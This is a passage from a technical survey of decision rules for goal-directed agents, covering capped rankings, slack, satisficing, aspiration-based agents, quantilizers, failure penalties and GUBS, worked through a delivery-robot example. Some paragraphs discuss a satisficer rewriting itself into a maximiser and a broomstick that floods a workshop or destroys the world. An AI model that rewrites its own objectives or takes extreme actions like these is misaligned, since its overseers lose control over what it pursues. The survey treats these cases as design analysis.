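The probability maximiser takes route 1, at a cost of 1000, because it always ranks a 0.999 probability of success above 0.99. If probabilities above some level, say 0.95, added no value, the robot would have no reason to accept a higher cost to exceed that level. A constraint also has this effect, but it treats every policy below λ as equally unacceptable, whether it succeeds 94% of the time or never. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that stop at a set level but still choose sensibly when no policy can reach it.

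### Capping each objective

*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) starts from Leibniz's ass, which stands halfway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, somebody may steal the other. The ass is too greedy to risk losing either, so it never moves and eventually dies. As a compromise, the paper proposes counting food only up to the amount the ass needs to survive, and then preferring the policy that loses the fewest plates.

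With the cap, all policies that keep the ass alive tie on food, so their ranking depends on the stolen plates. In an ordinary ranking without a cap, the plates would matter only when policies happened to tie on food.

The method is now known as thresholded lexicographic ordering. In the definition that Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use, every objective except the last has a threshold τ. To compare two policies, replace each value v by min(v, τ) and compare the results in order of rank. The first difference decides. For the delivery robot, with success first and cost second, the numbers are:

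| Option | Success, capped at 0.95 | Success, capped at 0.9995 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 1000 |
| Route 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 60 |
| Route 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 20 |
| Route 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the first three routes tie and the robot takes route 3, which has the lowest cost of the three. A constraint with λ = 0.95 gives the same answer if the robot must choose a single route. If it may randomise, both methods give a mix of routes 3 and 4. The two methods agree whenever the threshold is achievable, because the policies that tie at the cap are exactly the ones that meet the constraint.

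With a threshold of 0.9995, no route satisfies the constraint, but the capped ranking still returns route 1. This is useful for a robot that has to do something, but below its threshold the agent is a probability maximiser, so Freire and Delgado's theorem applies to it in full. The robot would switch to a route that succeeded with probability 0.9991 even if that route cost a million. Setting a very high threshold as a precaution therefore leaves the designer with a probability maximiser, which the threshold was meant to prevent.

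### When the agent applies the threshold at every step

So far the threshold has applied to whole policies. Learning methods usually choose one action at a time, and applying the same threshold to each action can give poor results.

Suppose a robot turns a corner and finds the street clear or blocked, with probability 0.5 each. Its best chance of success is 1 on the clear street and 0.5 on the blocked one, so it can achieve 0.75 overall. The threshold for success is a probability of 0.6. On the clear street, the robot may settle for an easy route with a 0.6 chance of success. On the blocked street it can't reach 0.6, so it maximises its chance of success, whatever else it sacrifices, and gets 0.5. Its overall chance is then 0.55, which misses a threshold it could have met.

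Gábor and colleagues apply the cap at every step of their calculation, which also gives 0.55 here. They show that the result is a lower bound on the true capped value and accept that the method may miss the best policies.

A robot that applies the threshold step by step may also never reach its goal. Tercan and Prabhu show this in a small maze, where the first objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid penalised squares. Without discounting, every action that keeps the goal reachable meets the threshold, so the robot can stay on harmless squares for ever, as with the "wait" action. Discounting makes the first objective's value rise as the robot gets closer to the goal, but then no single threshold suits the whole maze, because one low enough for the starting square lets the robot turn back when it is nearly there.

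Earlier experiments had not shown this failure. Tercan and Prabhu think this is because the second objective in those experiments was to save time, which gets the agent to the goal anyway. A delivery robot whose second objective is to save money has no such incentive to reach its goal, since standing still costs nothing.

Their own method evaluates whole runs. It finds the highest-ranked objective still below its threshold and adjusts the policy to improve that objective in ways that should not lower those ranked above it. In the setting where the older methods never reached the goal, only 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy with 90% success. When the order was reversed, with penalised squares first and time second, 7 of 10 did.

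### Slack: giving up a little of the best

A threshold is a fixed number, and choosing a good one requires some idea of what is achievable. Slack is instead measured from the best achievable value. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduce slack because a strict ranking of objectives allows no trade-offs, even when accepting a minimal risk would bring a large saving.

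The delivery robot's best success probability is 0.999. With a slack of 0.01, it may use any policy that achieves at least 0.989, so it can move from route 1 to route 3. This lowers its success probability by 0.009 and its cost by 980 units per delivery. If the best route had a success probability of only 0.75, the same slack would allow any policy that achieves at least 0.74, whereas no policy would meet a fixed threshold of 0.989. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use slack to reduce damage instead of cost.

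Wray and colleagues test their method on a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. At each junction, an attentive driver becomes tired with probability 0.1. While the driver is attentive, the car prioritises travel time, but a slack of ten seconds lets it take a slower route to reach roads where it can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, the car prioritises avoiding manual driving. On a map of streets in Boston, the computed policy takes a fairly direct route when the driver is attentive and a longer one, on roads where the car can drive itself, when the driver is tired.

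The slack applies to the whole journey, but the algorithm enforces it at each junction. To keep the total loss below δ, it lets each action fall short of the best by at most

η = (1 − γ)δ,

where γ is the discount factor. As with Skalse and colleagues' tolerance, a loss of η at every step adds up to at most η/(1 − γ), which here equals δ. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of ten seconds, that allows a tenth of a second per junction.

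This guarantee is safe but allows only very small sacrifices. With a slack of 0.01 and the same γ, the delivery robot may give up only 0.0001 in any one decision. Choosing route 3 gives up 0.009 at once, so the rule forbids it and the robot goes back to paying 1000. As γ approaches 1, the value needed for a true probability of success, the allowance shrinks to zero. Tercan and Prabhu consider slacks that satisfy the guarantee generally too tight to express what users want.

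Designers can ignore the formula and allow the full 0.01 at every step, but then nothing keeps the total loss below 0.01.

### Slack over the whole run

The alternative is to apply the slack once, to the policy as a whole. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, do this by solving a series of constrained problems:

1. Find the lowest possible value of the first cost.
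2. Minimise the second cost, subject to the first being at most its lowest value plus its slack.
3. Minimise the third cost under both limits, and so on.

Each step solves the linear program from constrained planning, with a limit computed during planning. The first problem has no limits, and its solution satisfies the limits of the second, so a solution exists whenever the first problem has one. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over constraints. They must also assume that a policy which never reaches the goal has infinite cost under the first objective. If that objective is the probability of success, waiting carries no penalty, so the designer has to remove waiting loops separately.

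As with constraints, the best policy may be random. Route 3 uses all but 0.001 of the delivery robot's slack of 0.01, so the robot uses the rest by sending one parcel in 90 by route 4. This saves an average of 0.17 units per delivery. Like a constrained agent, the robot gives up as much probability of success as it is allowed to, however little it saves.

Miura and colleagues compared the two kinds of slack on a simulated rescue mission, where a vehicle's first priority is to find a survivor quickly and its second is to save fuel. As they raised the slack, policies with state-by-state slack changed in sudden jumps, while those with whole-run slack traded time for fuel gradually. On larger grids, the plain linear program solved none of the problems within an hour. A version that builds only the promising parts of the model solved more than half of them, generating about 3,000 to 11,000 of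 the tens of millions of states.

More slack on one objective can hurt another. A larger slack on the first cost can lower the best value of the second. This tightens the limit on the second, which may leave less room to improve the third.

### Accepting anything that is good enough

Under capped rankings or slack, an agent no longer has to maximise success, but it optimises the next objective instead. For the delivery robot, that means minimising cost, so it takes route 3, where damage is certain. An agent that maximises nothing would accept any policy above a set level. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing in his work on how people decide with limited time and information.

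Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, describe the usual version, in which an agent searches until it finds an option above its aspiration level and then stops. Their example is an animal that has to find food about once every two days to survive, so its level is 0.5. They give each option the score

n · (E − R),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried it, E is its success rate so far and R is the aspiration level. The agent takes the option with the highest score. Suppose one feeding ground had food on 4 of 10 visits and another on 1 of 2. With R = 0.3 the scores are 1.0 and 0.4, so the animal keeps returning to the first ground, although the second has the better record. With R = 0.7 the scores are −3 and −0.4, so it explores the second. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that such a learner eventually always chooses an option above its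 level, if there is one.

Satisficing becomes optimising if the required level lies between the values of the best and second-best options. For the delivery robot, only route 1 meets a level of 0.995.

Satisficing was originally attractive because it saves search effort. It matters to writers on alignment because it might prevent the flooded workshop. Arbital suggests a broomstick that accepts any policy with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. The broomstick can find such a policy, carry it out and stop. Another bucket would raise the probability, but the rule does not count higher probabilities above 95% as better, so the broomstick has no reason to prefer ever more laborious policies.

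The limit has to apply to the expected value, not to the outcome itself. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that needs an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets that target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximiser whose utility stops rising at a certain number of paperclips would keep counting them, like Bostrom's AI.

Satisficing removes the reason for extreme effort but doesn't forbid it. Flooding the workshop is still acceptable, because it also fills the cauldron with at least 95% probability. Arbital adds that the broomstick could go on to destroy the world after 1 pm, since the rule doesn't prohibit that either. Part of its program might also still be a maximiser, such as a routine that makes memory use as efficient as possible.

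For the delivery robot, routes 1, 2 and 3 all meet the 0.95 threshold. If the robot chooses among them at random, it spends 360 units on average and causes damage two times in three. Under the capped ranking, it always takes route 3, which means it spends far less but causes damage more often.

### Would a satisficer stay one?

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily meet its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser achieves the highest expected value available, so it will reach the target if any policy can.

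Taken literally, this shows only that a satisficer would find it acceptable to become a maximiser. A delivery robot that accepts any option with at least a 0.95 probability of success would succeed with probability 0.999 as a maximiser and at least 0.95 as it is. Both options meet its threshold, so it has no preference between them. It might still rewrite itself if that were simpler than working out a plan. Building a separate maximiser to do the job would also meet the threshold.

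A satisficer can have a positive reason to change itself if it expects its later self to be too easily satisfied. Suppose a robot must make a delivery in two legs with at least a 0.95 chance of success overall, but when planning each leg it accepts any route with a 0.95 chance of completing that leg. If it takes such a route both times, its overall chance is only 0.95² = 0.9025. Becoming a maximiser would fix this, but so would requiring 0.975 on each leg, which gives about 0.951. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its later choices consistent with the original target, and it can do this by keeping track of the whole target, without maximising.

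### Passing a target from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents agents that try to bring the expected totals of several quantities into a set of acceptable values, called the aspiration set. The user chooses both the quantities and the set. If the user wants ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros, the quantities are oranges o, apples a and cost c, and the set is every combination with o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10, where neither fruit count is negative. The agent has no reason to prefer a lower cost within the set, and an expected total of eleven pieces of fruit falls outside it.

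*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the project's introduction, starts with the simplest case, in which the agent has to make one expected value equal a given number. For the robot that finds the street clear or blocked, the target might be a success probability of exactly 0.6. The robot can achieve anything from 0 to 0.75, so the target lies 80% of the way up its range. It keeps this relative position after it turns the corner. On the clear street, where the range goes up to 1, its new target is 0.8, and on the blocked street, where the range goes up to 0.5, it is 0.4. The average is 0.6, as required. Because the target is lower on the blocked street, the robot has no reason to take desperate measures there.

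With several quantities, the range becomes a shape with corners, and the agent keeps the target's position relative to those corners. A full step works like this:

1. Pick a candidate action by any rule, such as a safety criterion.
2. Pick other candidates that would pull the expected totals in different directions.
3. Give each candidate its own target, by moving a copy of the current one and, if necessary, shrinking it until it is achievable after that action.
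4. Choose between the candidates at random. The probabilities must keep the average inside the current target and make the first candidate as likely as possible.
5. Take the chosen action, observe the new state and convert the target to it.

Dima and colleagues prove that this always meets a target that is feasible at the start. The proof assumes that the agent can never return to an earlier state, which also excludes waiting loops.

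For the delivery robot, the target might be a success probability between 0.95 and 0.97. If the harmless route 2 is selected under a safety criterion, its success probability of 0.99 is too high, so the robot has to mix it with a less reliable route, such as route 4. It can then use route 2 for at most seven parcels in nine, which makes the average exactly 0.97. Making deliveries less reliable on purpose seems perverse. A target of 0.95 to 1 would let the robot use route 2 every time. An upper limit makes more sense for quantities like room temperature, where more is not better.

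The target applies only to the average probability of success, so an upper limit does not reliably stop a robot from becoming a maximiser. Becoming one for certain would give a success probability of 0.999, which is outside the range. But a robot that became a maximiser with probability 0.96 and otherwise stayed at the depot would succeed with probability 0.959, which is within the range. The target alone therefore excludes very little, and protection against extreme behaviour has to come from the rule that picks the candidates.

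### Choosing safely among acceptable actions

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this choice. The agent could prefer actions that make the totals more predictable, or stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learnt from watching people do similar tasks. A third criterion, which they call disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. In a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A robot in an empty corridor would typically score lower than one at the controls of a factory, so the criterion steers the agent away from positions where a fault could do a lot of harm.

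They advise against maximising or minimising any of these criteria outright, since that could bring back the extreme behaviour they want to avoid. Instead, the agent combines the criteria into a score and chooses at random, with better-scoring options more likely to be picked. Their proofs cover only whether the agent meets its target, not how much harm the criteria prevent.

They also argue that choosing at random between adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This depends on how common harmful actions are among the adequate ones. Two of the delivery robot's three adequate routes cause damage. If ten buckets fill the cauldron and the broomstick has time to carry 200, carrying a random number between 10 and 200 will almost always cause a flood.

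A quantilizer deals with this by choosing from a specified base distribution over actions. It ranks the actions by expected return and picks at random from the top n%. Suppose the base distribution is what human cleaners do when asked to fill a cauldron, and one in 10,000 floods the room. Even if floods rank highest, they make up only one in 1,000 of the top 10%, so a quantilizer with n = 10 floods the room at most that often. The protection weakens as n falls and the agent becomes more like a maximiser. With n = 0.01, the top group could consist entirely of floods.

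## A price on failure: combining success and cost in one utility

A threshold sets how much success is enough but doesn't account for the cost of a lost parcel. If the owner can put a price on that loss, the robot can treat failure as another expense and choose the option with the lowest expected total cost. It then needs no ranking, limit or aspiration level.

### The price implied by every choice

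Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, describe a traveller who is at home at 11 a.m. and has to reach the airport before 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. A probability maximiser leaves now. Most people would stay at home a little longer, which implies a limit on what the flight is worth to them. If two hours at home are worth $40, leaving now makes sense only if missing the flight would cost more than $40,000, because leaving now prevents just one missed flight per thousand trips.

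Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca*, adds the examples of a student who thinks that more study always improves the chance of passing an exam and an engineer who thinks that more maintenance always makes an aircraft safer. If they maximise the probability of success, the student studies in every free hour and the engineer spends all the available time on maintenance. An airline has to stop checking its aircraft at some point in order to fly them, even though the risk of a crash seems to justify putting safety above everything else.

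Freire and Delgado conclude that an agent should accept a small increase in risk if it saves enough money. One reason to state the exchange rate between risk and money is that people already use one. An owner who sends parcels by route 3 instead of route 1 has decided that preventing a lost parcel is not worth about 109,000 units. Unstated rates also tend to be inconsistent. If one depot spends 100,000 to save a parcel while another refuses to spend 100, the company could move money from the first to the second and lose fewer parcels for the same total spending.

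### Adding the price to the bill

Kolobov and colleagues illustrate a finite price on failure with a person who has an expensive concert ticket and remembers only on the day of the concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the traveller might miss the connection and therefore the concert. Suppose the ticket cost 300, the jet costs 10,000 and succeeds with probability 0.99, and the airline costs 150 and succeeds with probability 0.7. If missing the concert counts as a loss of 300, the expected cost is 10,003 for the jet, 240 for the airline and 300 for staying at home, so the traveller should take the airline.

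Kolobov and colleagues first equate the loss with the price of the ticket, and later with the pleasure of the concert. The pleasure is the better measure, because the ticket money is gone whatever the traveller does. A devoted fan might put the loss at 2,000.

For the delivery robot, let F be the price of a lost parcel. The robot minimises

expected cost + F · (1 − probability of success).

Route 4 has a total of 5 + 0.1F and route 3 has a total of 20 + 0.01F, so they are equal when 0.09F = 15, which gives F = 166.7. The other switching points follow in the same way:

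| Price of a lost parcel | Best option | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| below 5.56 | stay put | 0 |
| 5.56 to 166.7 | route 4 | 0.90 |
| 166.7 to 108,889 | route 3 | 0.99 |
| above 108,889 | route 1 | 0.999 |

Route 2 again never wins, and above 5.56 the robot has no reason to leave parcels at the depot on purpose.

If failure has a cost F, the agent will accept an extra cost of at most F times the gain in the probability of success. With F at one million, an improvement of one in two million is worth half a unit, so in the example where avoiding such a risk costs over a billion, the agent takes the action that costs 1. A price on failure also gives the broomstick a reason to stop. Suppose it puts the probability that the cauldron is not full at 0.001, each further bucket halves that probability, a bucket costs 1 and failure costs 10,000. The next four buckets are worth 5, 2.5,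 1.25 and 0.625, so it carries three more. The broomstick stops in time only if the cost of a bucket includes the water on the floor.

A penalised agent also avoids the reversals that a constraint can cause. Its choice between routes 3 and 4 does not depend on how many parcels a colleague delivers, and it has no reason to toss its coin again halfway through. However, it can't aim at a particular level of reliability. At F = 166.7, routes 3 and 4 and every mixture of them tie, but away from the switching points the robot makes the same choice for every parcel. Some reasonable options are not the best choice at any value of F. For example, a new route that succeeds with probability 0.95 at a cost of 15 would beat route 4 only if F were above 200, and route 3 only if F were below 125.

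### When a hopeful state costs more than a dead end

Charging F on arrival at a dead end looks simple, but Kolobov and colleagues found a flaw. Consider a state with only one action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε(F + 1). The expected total is

ε(F + 1) + (1 − ε)F = F + ε.

The agent can still succeed from this state but not from a dead end, yet this state has the higher cost. With F = 100 and ε = 0.01, its cost is 100.01 and the dead end's is 100. Raising F doesn't help, because the cost of this state rises too.

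The action is simply a bad bet, since it costs 1.01 for a 1% chance of avoiding a loss of 100. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent decline it. Whenever carrying on would cost F or more in expectation, the agent pays F and stops. The lowest expected cost J(s) from a state s is then

J(s) = min { F, min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ] }.

This model, called fSSPUDE, is the finite-penalty counterpart of iSSPUDE, which ranks success above cost. It is provably no harder to solve than a problem without dead ends. Every state is given an extra action, which costs F and ends the run as if the agent had reached the goal. The agent can then always end the run, so standard algorithms work. Dead ends also don't have to be identified in advance, because the calculated cost of continuing from one grows until it reaches F.

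In the four-state example, a safe attempt costs 5 and a risky one costs 8. If F, the price on failure, is below 16, the system should give up at once. If F is between 16 and 18, it should make a single risky attempt, and if F is above 18, it should repeat the safe procedure until the task ends. The decision does not depend on money already spent. With F = 100, a system that has spent 90 still carries on if it expects to need less than 100 more, so a single run can cost far more than F.

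### What a fixed penalty cannot guarantee

A large enough penalty makes the agent behave as if success came first, but how large depends on the problem. Freire and Delgado show that, when one policy is more reliable than another, any penalty above

cost of the more reliable policy / difference in probability of success

is enough to make it win. For routes 1 and 3, this gives 1000/0.009, or about 111,000, slightly above the exact switching point. A designer can calculate the bound only after working out the costs and probabilities, and Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty beforehand, although they say that a suitable value is usually easy to guess.

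Below that level, reliability can drop far. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. With a penalty of 4 for failure, both have an expected total cost of 3, so the agent is indifferent between a success probability of 0.5 and certainty. If failure really costs 4, this indifference is correct, because the second action costs 2 more but reduces the expected loss from failure by 2. It is a problem only if the designer chose 4 to deter failure rather than to reflect its actual cost.

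Crispino proves the stronger result that no finite penalty guarantees, across all problems, even a tiny share of the best achievable probability of success. If every way of reaching the goal costs at least the penalty F, giving up is at least as good as trying, even when success is certain. A delivery robot with a penalty of 1,000 might work well in a town but abandon every parcel in a region where each delivery costs 1,001.

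Whether this counts against the penalty depends on whether the delivery is worth exactly 1,000. If it is, nobody should pay 1,001 for it. But if the owner meant "deliver the parcel unless it is absurdly expensive", the penalty gave the robot the wrong instruction.

Discounting implicitly assigns a cost to failure. If each step costs 1 and an agent in a dead end incurs that cost forever, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. A designer who adjusts γ to make training more stable may therefore also change how much risk the agent accepts. Crispino proves that discounting has the same weakness as the penalty.

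### A bonus for success that no cost can cancel

Freire and Delgado wanted an agent that could trade reliability against cost without abandoning its goal when costs were high. In their model, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), a run with total cost C has the utility

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) if it does not.

The function u falls as the cost rises, but stays between a lowest value u_min and a highest value u_max. If K is larger than the difference R = u_max − u_min, every successful run is better than every failed one, whatever they cost. A fixed penalty does not ensure this, since a success that costs 1,500 is worse than giving up at a cost of 1,000.

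The agent still doesn't have to maximise its probability of success, because it compares gambles over runs. It may prefer a policy that is slightly more likely to fail if that policy's successful runs have a low enough cost. Freire and Delgado derive a limit on how much less reliable the preferred policy can be. Let policy π succeed with probability p, and let π′ succeed with a lower probability p′.

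1. However expensive π is, its expected utility is at least u_min + Kp.
2. At best, π′ succeeds at no cost. Its failed runs have the utility u_min, because an agent stuck in a dead end keeps paying for ever. Its expected utility is therefore at most p′(u_max + K) + (1 − p′)u_min.
3. For π′ to win, the second figure must exceed the first, which simplifies to p′(R + K) > pK, or

p′/p > K/(R + K).

Their two policies have success probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89 and costs of 1000 and 1, respectively. If R is 1, the ratio 0.89/0.90 equals K/(1 + K) when K is 89. The more reliable policy therefore has the higher utility whatever the costs are if K is above 89, but the costs can matter if K is lower. For example, with u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the lower-cost policy has the higher utility if K is below about 80.5.

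A designer can also work backwards from the condition to choose K. Crispino shows that setting K to αR/(1 − α) is enough to guarantee that the agent achieves at least a share α of the best possible probability of success. With R = 1 and α = 0.99, K is 99. The designer doesn't need to know anything about the problem the agent will face. According to Crispino and colleagues, the only other criterion known to give this guarantee for every α is a variant of MCMP, the rule that minimises cost among the most reliable policies.

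An agent using GUBS avoids the worst sacrifices for tiny gains in the probability of success. In one of Crispino's examples, one action costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.999999, while another costs a million more and always succeeds. With u(C) = e^(−0.4C), the agent takes the first action for any K between 1 and about 670,000.

For larger gains in the probability of success, however, the agent will accept any cost, because u is bounded. Suppose that K and R are both 1, and that the agent can choose between an action that costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.49 and one that costs a billion and always succeeds. The first has a utility of at most 0.98 and the second has at least 1, so the agent chooses the second. An agent with a fixed penalty for failure would do so only if that penalty were at least about two billion. Freire and Delgado's guarantee therefore suits a goal that matters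 more than any expense, except when the gain in probability is small, but it is a strange rule for an everyday goal such as delivering parcels.

The delivery robot shows both effects. With u(C) = e^(−0.01C), it takes route 4 if K is below 0.51, route 3 if K is between 0.51 and 90, and route 1 if K is above 90. At K = 91, it would still take route 1 even if that route's cost rose from 1000 to a billion, because u is already close to its minimum at 1000.

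### Why the agent must remember what it has spent

Under GUBS, the best action in a given place can depend on the money already spent. The first 100 units a robot spends lower u(C) = e^(−0.01C) by 0.63, but after it has spent 500, another 100 lower it by only 0.004. With K = 1, the robot at the depot takes route 3 if it has spent nothing, but route 1 if it has already spent more than about 450.

Freire and Delgado handle this by attaching the amount spent to each state, much as the product with an automaton records whether the robot has its coffee. "Depot, 0 spent" and "depot, 500 spent" become separate states. If the robot has already spent C, a step with cost c changes the utility by u(C + c) − u(C), and these changes add up to the right total for the whole run. The amount spent could grow without limit, so their first algorithm works backwards from a maximum that the user supplies, and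 its answer is approximate.

Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, eliminated the need for approximation with exponential utilities like the ones above. They proved that once accumulated cost passes some finite amount, the best policy is the one that ranks success above cost. Their algorithm computes that policy and the amount beyond which it is optimal, then works backwards from that amount to zero.

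The theorem makes the calculation possible, but it also shows an unattractive feature of the model. An agent that has had enough bad luck becomes a probability maximiser and will accept any further cost for a slightly better chance of success. People who keep spending to rescue a losing investment behave similarly. This happens in the model because u flattens at high costs. A straight-line u would avoid the problem, but it would have no lower bound, so the guarantee about the share of success would no longer hold.

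In their experiments, Freire and colleagues used a version of the river problem in which the agent has a 0.01 chance of falling in at each step along the bank, so even the bridge is not certain. With K = 1 and u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the results were:

| Position of the bridge | Ranking: success | Ranking: average cost | GUBS: success | GUBS: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 50 | 0.921 | 47.8 | 0.917 | 38.7 |
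| Row 100 | 0.961 | 94.0 | 0.959 | 61.6 |

The costs are averages over successful runs. With the more distant bridge, the agent saves about a third of the cost and gives up 0.2 percentage points of success. K = 1 guarantees only half of the best achievable probability, so the guarantee is a poor guide to the actual loss here. The agent also needs less memory than one would expect from the theory. When it could change its policy at only five well-chosen levels of cost, its expected utility was very close to the best possible.

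Memory can still be a serious problem in larger models, because the number of combinations to handle is the number of states times the number of spending levels. Crispino developed a search algorithm that examines only the promising combinations. In one navigation problem it stored 82 of them, while the earlier algorithm stored 145,740. It was up to 6.8 times faster on a problem about driving with unreliable tyres, but up to 6.5 times slower on the river problem, where bad routes were harder to rule out early.

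Crispino also tested whether the simpler methods could reproduce the results of GUBS. On one navigation problem and one river problem, he tried a range of penalties, discount factors and required success probabilities, and scored the resulting policies by the GUBS utility. Only discounting, with γ = 0.9, came close to the best score on both problems. The test shows that an ordinary penalty may not reproduce the results of GUBS. It doesn't show that GUBS leads to better decisions, because GUBS was also the scoring rule.

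Later work extends the method to agents that can't plan everything in advance. Crispino and colleagues give an approximate algorithm that simulates possible runs before each action. In *Reinforcement Learning with Utility-Based Semantic for Goals*, Polar, Delgado and Freire adapt GUBS to agents that learn by trial and error.

### Computing the reward from a required probability

Many operators know how reliable a system has to be but not what a failure costs. In *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Chanel and Watanabe (2026) let operators state the required probability of reaching the goal, and derive a formula for a goal reward large enough to guarantee it. The planner then maximises an ordinary utility without any constraint. The researchers also want a low average cost on successful runs, but this average is hard to optimise directly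 because it is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the policy, so their method uses a tractable approximation.

Freire and Delgado's condition gives a simple idea of how a reward can enforce a requirement. If the best achievable probability is p* and the required one is λ, then with R = 1 it is enough to set

K = λ/(p* − λ).

For the delivery robot with λ = 0.95, K is 0.95/0.049, or about 19.4, and with u(C) = e^(−0.01C) the robot takes route 3. Any K between 0.51 and 90 would lead to the same choice. A reward large enough for every case can be much larger than a particular case requires, and the excess can lead the robot to choose a route with a much higher cost. With λ = 0.99, the formula gives K = 110 and the robot takes route 1, although route 3 meets the requirement at a fiftieth of the cost.

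Roche and co-authors compared their formula with two established methods on two standard problems, Aircraft Routing and Exploding Blocksworld, in which an agent must stack blocks that may explode. It had a significantly lower expected cost than i-dual, which they class as a conservative lexicographic method. The other method, Chance-Constrained, lets the agent give up at no cost, so it favours failure in the same way as leaving parcels at the depot. Their formula avoids this bias because an agent that gives up forfeits the reward.

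### Unknown and offensive prices

In their work on conditional cost, Roche and colleagues object that tuning a failure penalty gives the operator only implicit control over the balance between safety and efficiency. The delivery robot example supports this, since raising the penalty F from 166 to 167 increases the robot's success probability from 0.90 to 0.99, while raising it further to 100,000 changes nothing. An operator who wants a particular level of reliability has to find it by trying different penalties.

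The same insensitivity helps an operator who doesn't know the exact price, because a rough price is risky only near a switching point. The owner of the delivery robot needs to know only that a lost parcel costs between 167 and about 109,000, which most owners could say without research. A planner can compute these ranges, and the owner can then choose one.

Agreeing on whose loss the price should measure can be harder. A courier company that refunds 50 units for a lost parcel might set F to 50, and its robot would then take route 4 and lose one parcel in ten. A customer waiting for medicine might value the same parcel at thousands of units. The calculation is correct for either figure, and the choice between them depends on the company's obligations.

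Some people also find it offensive to put a price on certain failures. A team planning an ascent of Everest may refuse to put a figure on a climber's life, but if it turns down a safer, more expensive route, it has still limited what it will pay to reduce the risk. Stating a price can do harm, though, if people start to treat a death as an expense that a large enough saving can offset, including when the person at risk has not agreed to it.

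A very high price on failure can still lead an agent to accept large costs, even though it may look like a compromise. If the owner of the delivery robot sets F to a million to show that every parcel matters, the robot takes route 1 and incurs a cost of 1000 for each delivery.

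## Side effects that no objective mentions

A delivery robot that considers only success and cost has no reason to prefer route 2 (cost 60), which is harmless, to route 3 (cost 20), which is equally reliable but causes damage. This is true whether its objectives are ranked, constrained, capped or combined using a penalty for failure. The robot has a reason to take route 2 only if it also considers the damage.

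### Where damage goes in the ranking

Suppose somebody has noticed the damage and told the robot to count it. The robot's choice then depends on where damage ranks:

| Objectives, in order | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Success, damage, cost | route 1 | It has the highest probability of success, so damage never comes into play |
| Success with a slack of 0.01, damage, cost | route 2 | Routes 1, 2 and 3 qualify, and only route 2 is harmless |
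| Success of at least 0.95, damage, cost | route 2 | The same three routes qualify |
| Damage, success, cost | route 2 | It is the most reliable of the harmless options |
| Damage, cost, success | stay put | It is the cheapest of the harmless options |

The table covers only the case where the robot chooses one option outright. If it may randomise, the second and third orderings still rule out damage, but the robot sends some parcels by route 4 to save money.

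The owner could also put a price on the damage. Any price above 40 makes route 2 better than route 3. At a price of 100, route 2 is best if a lost parcel costs between about 611 and 115,556. If a lost parcel costs more than that, the robot returns to route 1 and causes the damage, because 0.009 of a parcel is then worth more than the extra expense and the broken object together.

### A robot that never leaves the depot

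Putting damage avoidance first works in the table because some routes carry no risk. But a real robot can hit something whenever it moves. Suppose route 2 causes damage once in a million trips and route 4 once in ten million. Then only staying put carries no risk, so a robot that puts damage avoidance first never delivers anything.

The owner can get the robot moving again by allowing a small risk, say one in 100,000. Route 2 now qualifies, and the robot takes it because it is reliable. But if the robot may randomise, it will use up the rest of the allowance by sending about one parcel in 111,000 by route 1. This keeps the average risk within the limit and raises the probability of success very slightly, but it means the robot deliberately causes some damage.

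Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, survey methods that differ on whether the task or avoiding side effects comes first. In their own method, the robot puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can within a permitted loss in task performance, called the slack. It therefore keeps working when some harm is unavoidable, and they warn that this makes the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm. A method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh instead assumes that the robot may not change any feature of the environment that might matter. If the robot can't do its task without changing one, it asks a person which features it may change. In a later version, it stops work if the side effects prove unavoidable, which is right when it might injure someone but excessive when it might only leave a mark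 on a rug.

### Penalising lost options

Unlike in the cases so far, often nobody knows about the damage until the robot is at work. The survey mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it continued cleaning. Listing everything a cleaning robot should not spread would take too long, so researchers have looked for a general measure of disruption.

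Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a measure from the reward at every step:

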